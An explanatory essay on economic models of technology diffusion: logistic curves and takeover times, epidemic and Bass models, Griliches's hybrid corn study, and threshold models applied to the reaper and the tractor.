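# How fast new technologies spread: epidemic, probit and evolutionary models of diffusion

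## What diffusion is and how its speed is measured

The diffusion of a technology is its spread through a population of possible users after its first use. It is usually slow. Factory owners, farmers and households often keep using an older technique for decades, even when they know of a better one that is on sale and would save them money. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, quotes the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg on the "overall slowness" of the process and the wide variation in its pace between inventions. Her figures for American households support him. The washing machine took more than forty years to spread from a quarter of households to three quarters, and the video recorder took less than ten.

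Technologies can spread slowly even when they don't require expensive machinery. England introduced the postage stamp in 1840, and any government with a printing press could have done the same a year later. Yet a sample of thirty-seven independent states in Europe and the Americas took close to fifty years to follow, according to *Time for a Change* (Grübler, 1996).

The delay matters because economic growth depends more on diffusion than on invention, as Hall and Khan (2003) argue in *Adoption of New Technology*. A technique that few people use adds little to output. The delay now also matters for AI systems that work without a person approving or monitoring their actions, because most organisations may not use such systems until long after they become possible.

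### Terms and lags

An invention is the first demonstration that a technology can work. Innovation, as economists since Joseph Schumpeter have used the term, happens when someone first uses the technology in ordinary production or puts it on sale. Adoption is one user's decision to start using it, and diffusion combines all those decisions with how extensively each user goes on to use it. The payoff is the higher output or lower costs that users eventually get.

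Grübler's example is nuclear power. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed in 1942 that people could control a fission reaction. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began generating commercial electricity sixteen years later, and by the mid-1990s more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity.

Three easily confused lags separate these events. The first runs from invention to first use. Grübler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations of the past two centuries in which this lag typically lasted fifteen to forty years. That figure excludes the great majority of inventions, which nobody ever adopted. The second lag, from first use to majority use, is the one diffusion models are meant to explain. The third runs from majority use to a gain that shows up in productivity statistics. Hall attributes much of it to the time taken by complementary investment,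 meaning the training, related equipment and reorganisation of work that a technique needs before it raises productivity.

A published figure may cover more than one lag. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, estimate that twenty-five technologies took 44 years on average to reach a country, with a range from 7 years for the internet to 121 for steam and motor ships. They measure from the invention of the technology to its first use in the country. The 44 years therefore include the time before anyone used the technology and the time it then took to spread between countries, but not the time the country needed to bring it into general use.

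### The logistic curve and the takeover time

Plot the share of users against time and the result is usually an S: a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. The formula that researchers most often fit to it is the logistic curve,

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt))),

where s(t) is the share of the population that uses the technique in year t. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, summed up such curves by their ceiling, slope and origin. K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. The slope b sets how fast the share climbs. The constant a fixes the date: changing it slides the whole curve earlier or later and leaves the shape alone. (Griliches read the origin off his data as the year in which the share reached 10%.) The curve passes its halfway point, K/2, in year −a/b, and that is also when it rises fastest.

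A little rearranging turns the S into a straight line. Dividing K by s and subtracting 1 gives (K − s)/s = exp(−(a + bt)). Turn both sides upside down, take logarithms, and

ln(s / (K − s)) = a + bt.

The fraction on the left is the odds of use, the ratio of present users to eventual adopters who have not yet adopted. Its logarithm is the log-odds. Each year the odds are multiplied by e to the power b, which is 2.7 if b = 1.0 and 1.22 if b = 0.2. A researcher with a value for K can therefore plot the log-odds against time, draw a straight line through the points and take its gradient as b.

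A slope is hard to picture, so many authors convert it into a length of time. The takeover time is the time the share needs to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. At 10% there is one user for every nine still to come, and the log-odds are ln(1/9). At 90% there are nine users for every one to come, and the log-odds are ln 9. The line has to climb ln 9 − ln(1/9) = ln 81, about 4.39, and it climbs b each year, so the takeover time is

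ln 81 / b.

With b = 1.0 this comes to 4.4 years, and with b = 0.2 to 22 years. The early phase, from 1% to 10% of the ceiling, lengthens in the same proportion, from 2.4 years to 12, so a technique that spreads slowly can look like a failure for more than a decade.

Studies use different endpoints. Griliches timed the climb from 12% to 88%, which takes 4/b years. Hall timed the climb from 25% to 75%, which takes (ln 9)/b years, exactly half the takeover time. If the household goods she studied followed logistic curves with a ceiling of 100% of households, the takeover time was more than eighty years for the washing machine and under twenty for the video recorder.

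Grübler's measurements for the United States range about as widely. The canal network had a takeover time of 31 years, the railways 55 and surfaced roads 64. Cars replaced horses in 12 years, about as long as one horse or one car stayed in service. Across 265 American cases, the mean takeover time was 41 years, with a standard deviation of 42. The most common values lay between 15 and 30 years, but the mean is higher because a few processes ran for two or three centuries. These averages need some caution because the collection mixes machines with social changes such as the spread of literacy, contains few short-lived fashions (as Grübler notes), and excludes techniques that never took over, since they have no takeover time.

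The ceiling causes the most trouble in practice because it is often below 100%. Electric motors supplied about 4% of the horsepower in American factories in 1898 and levelled off at around 90% about four decades later. Hall suggests that other motors presumably suited some specialised uses better. Griliches found areas of poor corn land where hybrid seed settled at 30% to 60% of the acreage.

While diffusion is still under way, nobody knows the ceiling K for certain. If 40% of firms use a technique that every firm will eventually use, diffusion has not reached its halfway point, but if the ceiling is 50%, it is four fifths complete and growth has been slowing since the share passed 25%. Early data are little help in estimating K, because when s is small the log-odds are close to ln s − ln K, so a different K changes a but barely changes b. A technique that goes from 2% to 4% in one year has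 a slope of 0.71 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.77 if the ceiling is 30%. Two forecasters could fit those first years about equally well and disagree by a factor of three about the ceiling.

### Choosing what to count

Measuring diffusion as a share also requires choosing whether it is a share of firms, workers, output or tasks. Imagine an industry of 100 firms and 10,000 workers, in which twenty large firms employ 300 people each and eighty small ones employ 50 each. Sixteen of the large firms and four of the small ones have adopted a new technique. Each worker at the twenty adopters produces goods worth $150,000 a year, compared with $100,000 at the other firms. The technique accounts for one tenth of the tasks at the firms that have adopted it, with every hour of work weighted equally.

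| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use the technique | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Employment at those firms | 5,000 of 10,000 workers | 50% |
| Output of those firms | $750 million of $1,250 million | 60% |
| Tasks done with the technique | one tenth of half the work | 5% |

All four figures describe the same industry on the same day. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 0.2 reaches 60% almost 17 years after it reaches 5%, so anyone who mistakes one measure for another can misdate the process by that much.

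Measures based on firms and on employment differed in this way when steam power spread through American manufacturing. Atack, Bateman and Margo (2008), in *Steam power, establishment size, and labor productivity growth*, found that 17% of manufacturing workers were in establishments that used steam in 1850, and slightly more than half by 1880. Large establishments were much more likely to use steam than small ones, so the share of establishments with steam must have been lower than the share of workers. Steam's spread would therefore look slower if measured by establishments than by workers.

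Economists distinguish inter-firm diffusion, the spread of first use of a new technique between firms, from intra-firm diffusion, the rise in the share of a firm's work done with it. Most data sets do not record intra-firm diffusion. Comin and Mestieri point out that the traditional measure counts a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technique or all of them do. The two kinds of diffusion can happen years apart even in a simple case. Hardly any of the Iowa farmers in Griliches' data sowed their whole corn acreage with hybrid seed the first time they tried it.

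Measuring the amount of use rather than the number of users can change the shape of the curve as well as its date. Comin and Mestieri report a test on 3,921 pairs of a technology and a country, mostly with measures such as electricity output or card payments per head. The logistic curve fitted badly in 53% of them. In more than half of these failures the ceiling kept rising, as it did for cars, trucks and air freight. Such quantities have no natural maximum, whereas a share cannot pass 100%. By Grübler's account, cars had finished replacing horses on American roads by the 1930s, but their number kept growing for decades because people used them for commuting and for long journeys they had once made by train. Cars' share of road vehicles therefore reached its ceiling long before their number came near one. It is reasonable to expect a good logistic fit for a count of users in a fixed population,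 but much less so for a volume of use.

The right measure depends on the question. The share of firms using a technique is enough for a study of how news of it travels, but in studies of productivity or jobs it can badly overstate how far the technique has spread. The share of tasks is the better guide there, though statisticians collect it least often.

### Three explanations of the same curve

The three families of model in the title differ over what limits the speed of diffusion. In epidemic models, the limit is information, and people adopt after they learn about the technique from earlier adopters or come under their influence. Geroski (1999), in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the field, calls this the most common account of the S-curve and the probit model its leading rival. Probit models, also called threshold models, assume that potential users already know about the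 technique. Firms differ in their size, costs and abilities, and each adopts when the technique becomes profitable for it. In evolutionary models, the limit is how fast better firms grow. A practice gains share because the firms that use it expand faster than the others, which can happen even if no firm ever imitates another. Other explanations include herd behaviour, in which later users copy whatever the first few happened to choose.

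An S-shaped curve fits all of these, and Hall and Khan give the general reason. The share of users at any date is the running total of adoptions so far. If users rarely go back to the old technique, and adoption dates cluster around some middle year with fewer very early and very late, the running total forms an S-shaped curve regardless of what caused the clustering. Adoption dates can cluster because news passes from neighbour to neighbour. They can also cluster because the price falls steadily and most buyers place a middling value on the technique, while only a few value it very highly or hardly at all.

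Selection between firms can produce the straight log-odds line even when no firm adopts anything new. Suppose that no firm changes its methods, but the output of firms with a better practice grows by 6% a year and the output of the rest by 1%. The ratio between the two then grows by about 5% a year, so the better practice's share of output follows a logistic curve with a slope of roughly 0.05 and a takeover time of nearly ninety years. Someone who saw only the curve could easily attribute the slow spread to ignorance or high costs. To find the cause, a researcher needs evidence from individual firms on whether late adopters had heard of the technique, whether it would have been profitable for them, and how much of the rise came from firms that switched.

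## Epidemic models: adoption as the spread of information

Epidemic models treat news of a technique like an infection. Users pass it to non-users, so it spreads faster as the number of users grows, then slows when few people are left who haven't heard it.

### From chance meetings to the logistic curve

Suppose a share s of the N farmers in a district already plant a new kind of seed. The model makes some strong assumptions. N never changes, every farmer could use the seed, and nobody who adopts it gives it up. Farmers learn about it only by talking to users. Each farmer has c conversations a year with people drawn at random from the whole district, so the chance that the other person is a non-user is 1 − s. Each conversation between a user and a non-user has the same chance, h, of leading the non-user to adopt the seed, whoever the two are and whatever the year.

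The Ns users then have Nsc conversations a year. Of these, Nsc(1 − s) are with non-users, and a fraction h of them produce a new user. Dividing by N to get shares, and writing b for ch, gives the contagion equation:

ds/dt = b s(1 − s).

The equation includes s because users spread the news, and 1 − s because only non-users can still respond to it. Dividing both sides by s(1 − s) turns the left-hand side into the yearly change in the log-odds of use, so the log-odds rise by a constant b each year. The share therefore follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

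Suppose that the district has 1,000 farmers, that each has 25 conversations about seed a year, and that 4% of the conversations between a user and a non-user lead to adoption. Then b = 1. Ten users have 250 conversations a year, nearly all of them with non-users, and persuade about 10 farmers a year to adopt. At 500 users, half of the 12,500 conversations are with non-users, and the rate is 250 adoptions a year. At 900 users, only a tenth of the 22,500 conversations are with non-users, and the rate falls to 90. Starting from ten users, the district takes 2.4 years to reach 10% adoption, 4.6 years to reach half and 6.8 years to reach 90%. Starting from a single user adds 2.3 years to each of these times but leaves the takeover time, from 10% to 90%, at 4.4 years. The takeover time lengthens only if farmers talk less often or are harder to persuade.

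David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, credits this argument to the economist Edwin Mansfield, who in 1961 wanted a reason for fitting logistic curves to the spread of industrial machinery.

### Outside sources and the Bass model

The contagion equation cannot explain how diffusion begins, because with no users the growth rate is zero. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, filled the gap in 1969 by letting people adopt without any contact with earlier users, for instance after seeing an advertisement. In his model, people who have not yet adopted do so at a yearly rate of p + qs. The coefficient p stands for outside influence and q for the influence of earlier users. Multiplying by the share of people who have not yet adopted gives

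ds/dt = (p + qs)(1 − s).

If p = 0, this is the contagion equation again. If q = 0, growth is fastest at the start and slows from then on, so the adoption curve is not S-shaped. If both are positive, sales rise to a peak and then fall when q is larger than p, and fall from the start when q is smaller. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives blockbuster films as an example of sales that fall from the start.

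They also work through the example of a room temperature control unit with 16 million eventual buyers, p = 0.1 and q = 0.41. Each year's sales in the table are calculated from the share reached by the end of the previous year. Sales are in millions, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Year | Sales due to outside sources | Sales due to earlier buyers | Total sales | Share of eventual buyers reached |
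|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 1.60 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 2.03 | 23% |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 2.39 | 38% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.54 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.63 | 2.38 | 68% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 1.42 | 1.93 | 80% |

Although q is four times p, outside sources account for about half the sales in these six years, because at first there are few buyers to imitate. They also bring the peak forward, from a share of 50% under pure contagion to 38% in the Bass equation with these values. Many real diffusion curves rise fastest before the halfway point, according to Metcalfe in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, so a model with some outside influence has an advantage over pure contagion.

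In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Bass tested the model on the sales histories of eleven household products and found that it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well. Forecasting sales of a new product is harder because, as Lilien and colleagues warn, a firm can estimate p and q reliably only after several periods of sales, by which time it has made its main investment decisions. The firm can instead use p and q from a similar product, but most well-documented products are successful ones, so the forecast will tend to be too favourable.

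### Hybrid corn

The best-known economic study of diffusion predates both Mansfield's argument and Bass's model. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) tried to explain why American farmers in some places switched to hybrid seed much earlier and faster than in others. Breeders produce this seed by inbreeding strains of corn for several generations and then crossing them. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than the older open-pollinated varieties, but a hybrid bred for Iowa was of little use in Alabama. Griliches therefore described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing, which breeders had to apply separately in each region.

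He fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in 31 states and in 132 of the smaller crop reporting districts within them. He chose each ceiling by eye, dropped the years in which the share was below 5% or above 95% of it, and fitted a straight line to the log-odds of the rest. These are his results for five states, with takeover times calculated from his slopes:

| State | Year in which hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling | Slope b | Takeover time | Ceiling |
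|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 years | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 years | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 years | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 years | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 years | 80% |

Alabama's farmers began five years after Tennessee's but then switched faster.

Griliches attributed the starting dates to seed producers. Southern farmers could hardly have adopted in 1936, because nobody had bred satisfactory hybrids for them before the mid-1940s. Seed companies first went where they expected the largest profits, in areas with dense corn acreage and large plots. In the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, salesmen called on each farmer and sold almost 90% of the seed. Southern plots were too small to make such visits profitable, so farmers there had to buy seed at a store. The breeder Donald Jones had devised the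 practical method of crossing in Connecticut, but the commercial business developed in the heart of the Corn Belt, near its customers.

The statistical evidence for this explanation is less clear. Corn acreage thins out steadily with distance from the Corn Belt, so the map of starting dates would look nearly the same whether companies entered the most profitable areas first or seed spread from each area to the next. Across the districts, the correlation between the density of corn acreage and the starting date was −0.55, but it weakened to −0.08 once Griliches allowed for the starting dates of neighbouring areas. Density showed a clear effect of its own only after he combined the districts into larger areas. Stronger evidence comes from a district in southeastern Pennsylvania, which had denser corn acreage than the districts around it and reached 10% before any of them. Spread from neighbours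 cannot explain its early start.

Griliches attributed the slopes to farmers' profits. A 20% gain in yield adds 8 bushels an acre on land that used to yield 40, but only 3 on land that used to yield 15. Two measures, the average yield before hybrids and the acres of corn per farm, accounted for about two thirds of the variation in slopes between states. Between districts, they accounted for slightly over 60% or almost 70%, depending on the form of the equation. An index of living standards added nothing significant. Griliches thought profit worked partly through information, since a farmer needs less evidence to notice a large difference than a small one.

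Griliches could attribute the slopes to farmers only if seed was not scarce. The sociologist Bryce Ryan, whom he cites, thought that there had been too little seed for most farmers in the early 1930s, but that the shortage had rarely held back anyone who wanted to switch. But Griliches had no figures on advertising or sales effort. Salesmen also visited the Corn Belt farms with high yields and large acreages, so some of the effect he found for profit may have been due to them.

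The same two measures accounted for 71% of the variation in ceilings between states. In regions where the average gain was large, every farmer stood to profit, but where it was small, some would have lost money on the seed, especially those who grew corn only to feed themselves and a few animals and had no use for a larger crop.

Government statisticians estimated each year's share from postal questionnaires that about 70% of farmers did not return, and they had instructions to adjust the figures with a growth curve when in doubt. Griliches read their correspondence and concluded that they had given far more weight to the replies they received than to the curve. Even so, the close fit of his logistic curves is not strong evidence about how farmers learned. He did not present it as such, and called the curve a "summary device".

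### The Iowa interviews and the dispute with sociologists

Before Griliches analysed regional totals, Ryan and his research assistant Neal Gross had asked individual farmers about their decisions. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, Ryan designed a survey in 1942 and assigned Gross to interview 300 farmers in two Iowa communities, Scranton and Grand Junction. They published their findings in 1943 and later in a longer bulletin. In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross report that hybrid seed went from experimental to almost universal use in little more than ten years, but that some farmers planted it ten years or more before others did. Most farmers had first heard of it from salesmen, but neighbours did the most to persuade them to try it.

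The contagion equation combines hearing about a technology and deciding to adopt it into a single event, but these farmers experienced them separately. In Bass's terms, awareness came mainly from outside sources and persuasion mainly from earlier users. Beal and Bohlen (1957), drawing on the Iowa study and similar research, therefore treated awareness as an early stage of adoption, at which a farmer might know the name of hybrid corn but not what it would do.

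Even after they were persuaded, farmers first tried hybrids on only part of their land. A chart that Griliches drew partly from Ryan's data shows that first-time users began planting a larger share of their land with hybrids only late in the process. One would expect this if farmers learned from each other, because a farmer surrounded by successful fields of hybrid corn has less to learn from a trial on his own land.

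Griliches nevertheless concluded that social differences between farmers tended to cancel out over whole regions, leaving economic variables as the main determinants of the pattern. By David's account, this annoyed rural sociologists. They answered that the pace of adoption depended on how well a technique fitted farmers' existing practices and beliefs, and on the social ties through which persuasive information reached them. Griliches replied that these factors affect both how profitable a technique is and how profitable it appears, so contrasting them with profit was a "false dichotomy". David considers this reply partly a retreat and partly a way of broadening "profitability" to include everything.

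David's second point is serious. If profitability includes whatever makes a farmer keen on a technique, no evidence could count against profitability as an explanation. But Griliches tested a narrower claim, which would have failed if yields and acreages had been unrelated to the slopes. The greater difficulty was that, as Griliches admitted, poor farmers and poor corn land usually went together. He could separate them only in a few places, such as the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and the Dakotas, where the corn land was poor but the farmers were not, and adoption was slow.

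Much of the dispute also arose because the two sides studied different questions. Griliches compared regions, whereas Ryan and Gross compared farmers within a region. Education could determine which farmers adopted first in every county without making adoption faster in some counties than in others.

### Mansfield's twelve innovations

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, applied a similar method to industry, using data on how quickly firms in four industries adopted twelve important innovations, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine. According to Metcalfe's summary, it took five to ten years on average, and in many cases longer, for half the major firms in an industry to begin using an innovation. For an industry of twenty firms in which one has adopted at the start, a logistic curve that reaches half in five years has a slope of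 0.59 and a takeover time of 7.5 years. If it reaches half in ten years, the slope is 0.29 and the takeover time is 15 years.

In Mansfield's model, the fraction of remaining non-adopters that adopt an innovation during a given period depends on the proportion of firms already using it, its profitability and the investment it requires. Mansfield did not specify the exact form of this dependence. He approximated the unknown function with a Taylor expansion, a power series from which he dropped the terms of third order and above. After he added a starting condition, the result was a logistic curve.

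He then estimated a slope for each innovation and tried to explain why the slopes differed. More profitable innovations spread faster, and those that required a larger investment spread more slowly. These two factors accounted for about nine tenths of the variation. The durability of equipment, the growth of the firms and the state of the business cycle added nothing to the explanation.

Nine tenths is impressive, but a close fit is easier to get with twelve innovations than with a hundred. It is also poor evidence that firms learned from each other, because the contagion equation could describe many other processes. It sets the growth of the share s equal to a constant times s(1 − s), which is the simplest formula for any process in which growth depends smoothly on s and is zero when nobody or everybody uses the technique. Griliches had made much the same point four years earlier, noting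 that the logistic curve follows from a quadratic approximation to a general process of adjustment.

### Testing the premises

Random mixing is the least realistic assumption. Farmers talk mostly to their neighbours, so news can spread through one district years before it reaches the next. The two districts' combined adoption curve is then flatter than either district's own curve. If hybrid seed spreads with a slope of 1.0 in two districts of equal size, but six years later in one than in the other, each district has a takeover time (from 10% to 90% adoption) of 4.4 years. Their combined share takes 8.8 years to make the same rise, as if the slope were 0.5, entirely because of the six-year lag.

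David raised this problem against Griliches's study. State boundaries are arbitrary for this purpose, and a single curve for the whole country would be much flatter than the curves for many of its regions. If the slope measured profit, this would imply that hybrid corn was less profitable in the country as a whole than in those regions. The effect appears in Griliches's own figures. The slope for Illinois is 0.79, but in seven of the nine Illinois districts he lists it is between 0.91 and 1.18. He knew that mixed areas had lower slopes but found no way to correct for it.

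Hybrid seed was also not better for everyone from the start. Henry Wallace founded Pioneer, the first company devoted to producing it, in 1926, but Pioneer did not sell a hybrid that lasted more than a few years until 1931. In Louisiana, where the ceiling was 53%, farmers never found hybrids worth planting on almost half the corn acreage in the period Griliches studied. Metcalfe adds that suppliers usually keep improving a technique after its launch, and that its older rivals may improve too, so there is no particular reason for the slope to stay constant.

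David's main objection is to the assumption that users are alike. Hybrid plants took up more nutrients, so to get the full benefit a farmer had to supply more fertiliser and water and control more weeds, and might need a fertiliser tank or a new well. A farmer who switched completely also needed enough cash to buy seed again after a failed harvest. Farms differed in acreage, access to credit, family labour and schooling. Some farmers could therefore know all about hybrid corn and still be right to refuse it, and further conversation would not change their minds until their situation changed.

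David argues that Griliches had no place for such people because he supplied no theory of individual choice. Griliches related the speed of adoption to the average profit in a region, without explaining why farmers who stood to gain did not all switch at once. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because Griliches did suggest that farmers needed time to gather evidence, though he never developed the idea into a model of how one farmer decides. A related difficulty is that, according to Steffens and Murthy, first-purchase sales of household goods quite often have two peaks, whereas the basic Bass model allows only one. Two peaks are easier to explain if a product has distinct groups of buyers who respond to different kinds of information.

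The epidemic model is most convincing when a technique is cheap, easy to try and much better than the old one. Hybrid seed nearly met these conditions in good corn country. A farmer could try it on a few acres without a large investment such as a well, and Griliches estimated that the return on the extra cost of seed in Kansas was 300% to 1,000%. Costs alone can hardly explain why some Iowa farmers passed up such gains for ten years. Doubt is a more natural explanation, and it fits what farmers told Gross about their neighbours' influence.

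Griliches's link between slopes and profit also holds up fairly well against the pooling objection. Across states, a 10% higher yield was associated with a slope about 6.5% higher. Across the much smaller districts, the slope was 5.6% higher. If mixing dissimilar areas had created the link, it should have weakened more in the district comparison.

This defence does not easily apply to Mansfield's innovations, most of which were plant and equipment. A railway could not try diesel power as cheaply as a farmer could try a few bags of seed, and even a fully informed railway might still have had good reasons to keep running its steam engines.

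## Probit models: adoption when it becomes profitable for each user

Probit models explain slow diffusion by cases in which a user knows about a technique but would not yet profit from it. For example, a farmer with ten acres of wheat may be right not to buy a harvesting machine, however much he knows about it.

### The break-even threshold

Suppose a harvesting machine costs a farmer C dollars a year in interest, repairs and wear, however much grain he cuts with it. It saves L days of labour on each acre, and a day's labour costs w dollars. On a farm with z acres of grain, the machine saves wLz dollars a year, so it pays for itself only if z is greater than

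z* = C / (wL).

This break-even value, z*, is the threshold. If the machine costs $45 a year and saves half a day's labour per acre, and labour costs $1 a day, the threshold is 90 acres. It drops to 60 acres if the wage rises to $1.50 or the machine's yearly cost falls to $30.

Besides acreage, the trait z can be anything that makes the technique worth more to one user than to another, such as a factory's output, the skill of its managers or the number of subscribers on a telephone exchange.

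Let F(z) be the share of farms with no more than z acres of grain. The farms above the threshold adopt, so the share of adopters is

s = 1 − F(z*).

If the farms do not change, this share can grow only when z* falls. David calls the result a moving equilibrium. At every moment, all the farmers who would gain from the machine have bought it, and the rest are "rational non-adopters". In the epidemic model, by contrast, many farmers who would gain from the machine have not yet heard about it.

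The American biologist Chester Bliss coined the name "probit", short for "probability unit", in 1934 for a method of analysing how many insects die at each dose of an insecticide. Each insect has its own tolerance and dies if the dose exceeds it. If tolerances follow a bell curve, the share killed rises along an S-curve as the dose increases. In the economic version, firms or farms replace the insects, and the growing advantage of the new technique replaces the dose. Strictly, a probit model has a normal distribution of tolerances, but economists who study diffusion use the name for threshold models in general.

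### From thresholds to a logistic curve

A threshold that falls steadily through a population of mostly middling farms traces an S-curve. To get an exact logistic curve, David assumes that z has a log-logistic distribution, which has a long tail of large values. If the median farm has M acres of grain, the odds of adoption under this distribution are

s / (1 − s) = (M / z*)^g.

The shape g describes how alike the farms are. A high g means that most of them are close to the median, and a low g means that they vary widely. Now let the threshold start at z₀ and fall at a continuous rate of m a year, so that z*(t) = z₀ exp(−mt). Taking logarithms gives

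ln(s / (1 − s)) = g ln(M / z₀) + gmt.

The log-odds rise along a straight line, as they do under contagion, but here the slope b is g times m.

Suppose g = 2, m = 10% and the median farm size is 30 acres. When the threshold is 90 acres, three times the median, the odds of adoption are one to nine, so 10% of farms have the machine. Half have it once the threshold falls to 30 acres, and 90% once it falls to 10. The slope is 0.2 and the takeover time is about 22 years, although no farmer lacked information or made a mistake. If the threshold stopped falling at 15 acres, adoption would level off at 80%.

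The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The threshold starts at 90 acres in every case except the one where the machine saves twice as much labour, where it starts at 45.

| Case | Slope b | Takeover time | Half of farms have adopted by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2, m = 10% | 0.20 | 22.0 years | 11.0 |
| Machine saves twice as much labour per acre | 0.20 | 22.0 years | 4.1 |
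| Farms are more alike (g = 4) | 0.40 | 11.0 years | 11.0 |
| Threshold falls more slowly (m = 5%) | 0.10 | 43.9 years | 22.0 |
| Every farm's acreage also grows by 2% a year | 0.24 | 18.3 years | 9.2 |

Doubling the labour saved makes the machine far more profitable, and adoption runs about seven years ahead of the first case, but the slope does not change. David concludes that a slope estimated from such a process is not evidence of how profitable the innovation is compared with the old technique. A researcher also cannot work out g and m from the slope alone, since g = 4 with m = 5% also gives 0.2. If the researcher also knows how large the first adopters' farms were relative to the median, they can work out g from the constant term and then m from the slope.

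Griliches found that hybrid corn spread faster where it raised profits more. Under the threshold model, adoption in those places should have started earlier but risen no faster, unless their farms were more alike or their threshold fell more quickly. Learning therefore explains his result more easily than thresholds do. The threshold model is more plausible for the industrial machines that Mansfield studied. David suspects that the effect of profitability in Mansfield's results came from the innovations that needed heavy fixed investment, and that Mansfield's measures partly captured how much output firms expected to produce.

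### The mechanical reaper

David first used this approach in 1966 to explain why farmers in the American Midwest took so long to buy the reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick in 1834, but farmers bought few until the mid-1850s. According to the Richmond Fed, the traditional explanation for why sales then rose was the Crimean War, which limited grain exports from the Black Sea and drove up world wheat prices. David argued that until then most American farms had been too small for the machine.

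The alternative was to cut grain by hand with a cradle, a scythe fitted with a frame to catch the stalks. Harvesting by cradle took about the same labour per acre on any farm, whereas the yearly cost of a reaper was spread over the acres it cut. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, an unsigned paper that takes its figures from later discussions of David's study, puts his threshold, the acreage above which a reaper was cheaper, at about 46 acres at the start of the 1850s. The threshold exceeded the average farm's wheat acreage by 21 acres in 1849–53, but by only 5 acres over the next four years.

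The gap closed because wages in the Midwest rose relative to the price of reapers, which lowered the threshold, and because farms grew as grain production moved west. The reaper had also changed since the 1830s, and David counts the improvements that McCormick patented in 1845 among the conditions for its success.

But the number of farmers who should have bought a reaper depends on how many farms were much larger than average, so we cannot work it out by comparing the threshold with the average farm. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, therefore used the whole distribution of farm sizes to predict the number of reapers in Ontario, where they spread about a decade later than in the United States. His estimates followed the actual path of adoption.

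Pomfret also recalculated the number of reapers with one cause of change removed at a time. Improvements in design mattered most. A later type of reaper, for example, raked the grain automatically and needed one operator instead of two. The growth of farms came second and the price of labour relative to machines third, whereas David had ranked these prices first. Pomfret also found that the effect of each change depended on where the threshold already stood. A rise in wages that led few farmers to buy reapers while the threshold was far above the size of most farms could lead many to buy them once the threshold reached the middle of the distribution, where farms were most numerous.

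### Shared and hired reapers

Both studies assumed that each farmer needed his own reaper. But Pomfret estimated that one machine could harvest around 110 acres a year. Two neighbours with 25 acres of grain each could have shared a reaper. Their combined acreage would have passed David's threshold and used only about half of the machine's capacity.

Many farmers did share reapers. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, drew a random sample from McCormick's sales ledgers and found that joint purchasers had bought 24% of the reapers in 1854 and 23% in 1859. He left out cases in which the second man had only guaranteed the loan. Other owners cut their neighbours' grain for a fee. McCormick advertised in 1849 that many buyers had earned back the price of the machine this way in a single year. An advertisement is weak evidence, but farmers'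 diaries also mention sharing.

This is a serious objection, because the threshold would disappear if every farmer could hire a reaper by the acre. Each farmer would compare the fee with the labour saved on that acre, regardless of the size of his farm. Olmstead also questioned the direction of causation. A farmer with a reaper could sow more grain without worrying about finding harvest hands, so some farmers may have had large acreages because they owned the machine.

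Pomfret had already considered renting and cooperation in Ontario, and found no evidence that they invalidated his model. Lewis Jones defended David's threshold in 1977 by attacking a different part of Olmstead's article. Olmstead had recalculated the threshold with less favourable assumptions, including higher interest rates (one manufacturer's credit terms in 1860 implied 29% a year), and reported that it more than doubled. Jones showed that it did not. In *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (1979), Olmstead admitted the mistake but replied that Jones had ignored or confused his main points.

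Later evidence on buyers strengthened Olmstead's case. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) collected extensive new data on early purchasers and found a surprising number of small farmers among them. They argue that local hiring and cooperation between neighbours made the reaper spread faster.

Pomfret's close fit does not resolve this, because a model can predict the number of machines correctly and still be wrong about who bought them.

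Scale still mattered when farmers shared a reaper. The harvest lasted only a few weeks, and the machine had to travel between farms whose grain ripened at about the same time. Whether sharing was profitable therefore depended on how many acres of grain one reaper could reach and whether neighbours could agree on its use.

### The tractor

The farm tractor is harder to reconcile with the view that users adopt a technology as soon as it is profitable. Farmers bought tractors much faster in the 1940s and 1950s than in the 1920s, even though the real price was about the same. Judged by price alone, they seem to have put off a profitable purchase for twenty years.

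Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that they did not. The paper's index of tractor quality, estimated from prices and technical characteristics, more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Wages also mattered, because working with horses took more labour. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses were therefore a sensible choice until rising wages made them expensive to use in the 1940s.

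Their model has no farm-size threshold because they assume that farmers can easily rent tractors, horses and land. Like David, they assume that informed farmers choose the cheapest method at current prices. The change is gradual because tractors and horses are close but imperfect substitutes. When tractor power becomes 1% cheaper relative to horse power, farmers use about 5.5% more of it relative to horse power. If the two were perfect substitutes, all farmers would switch as soon as tractors became cheaper.

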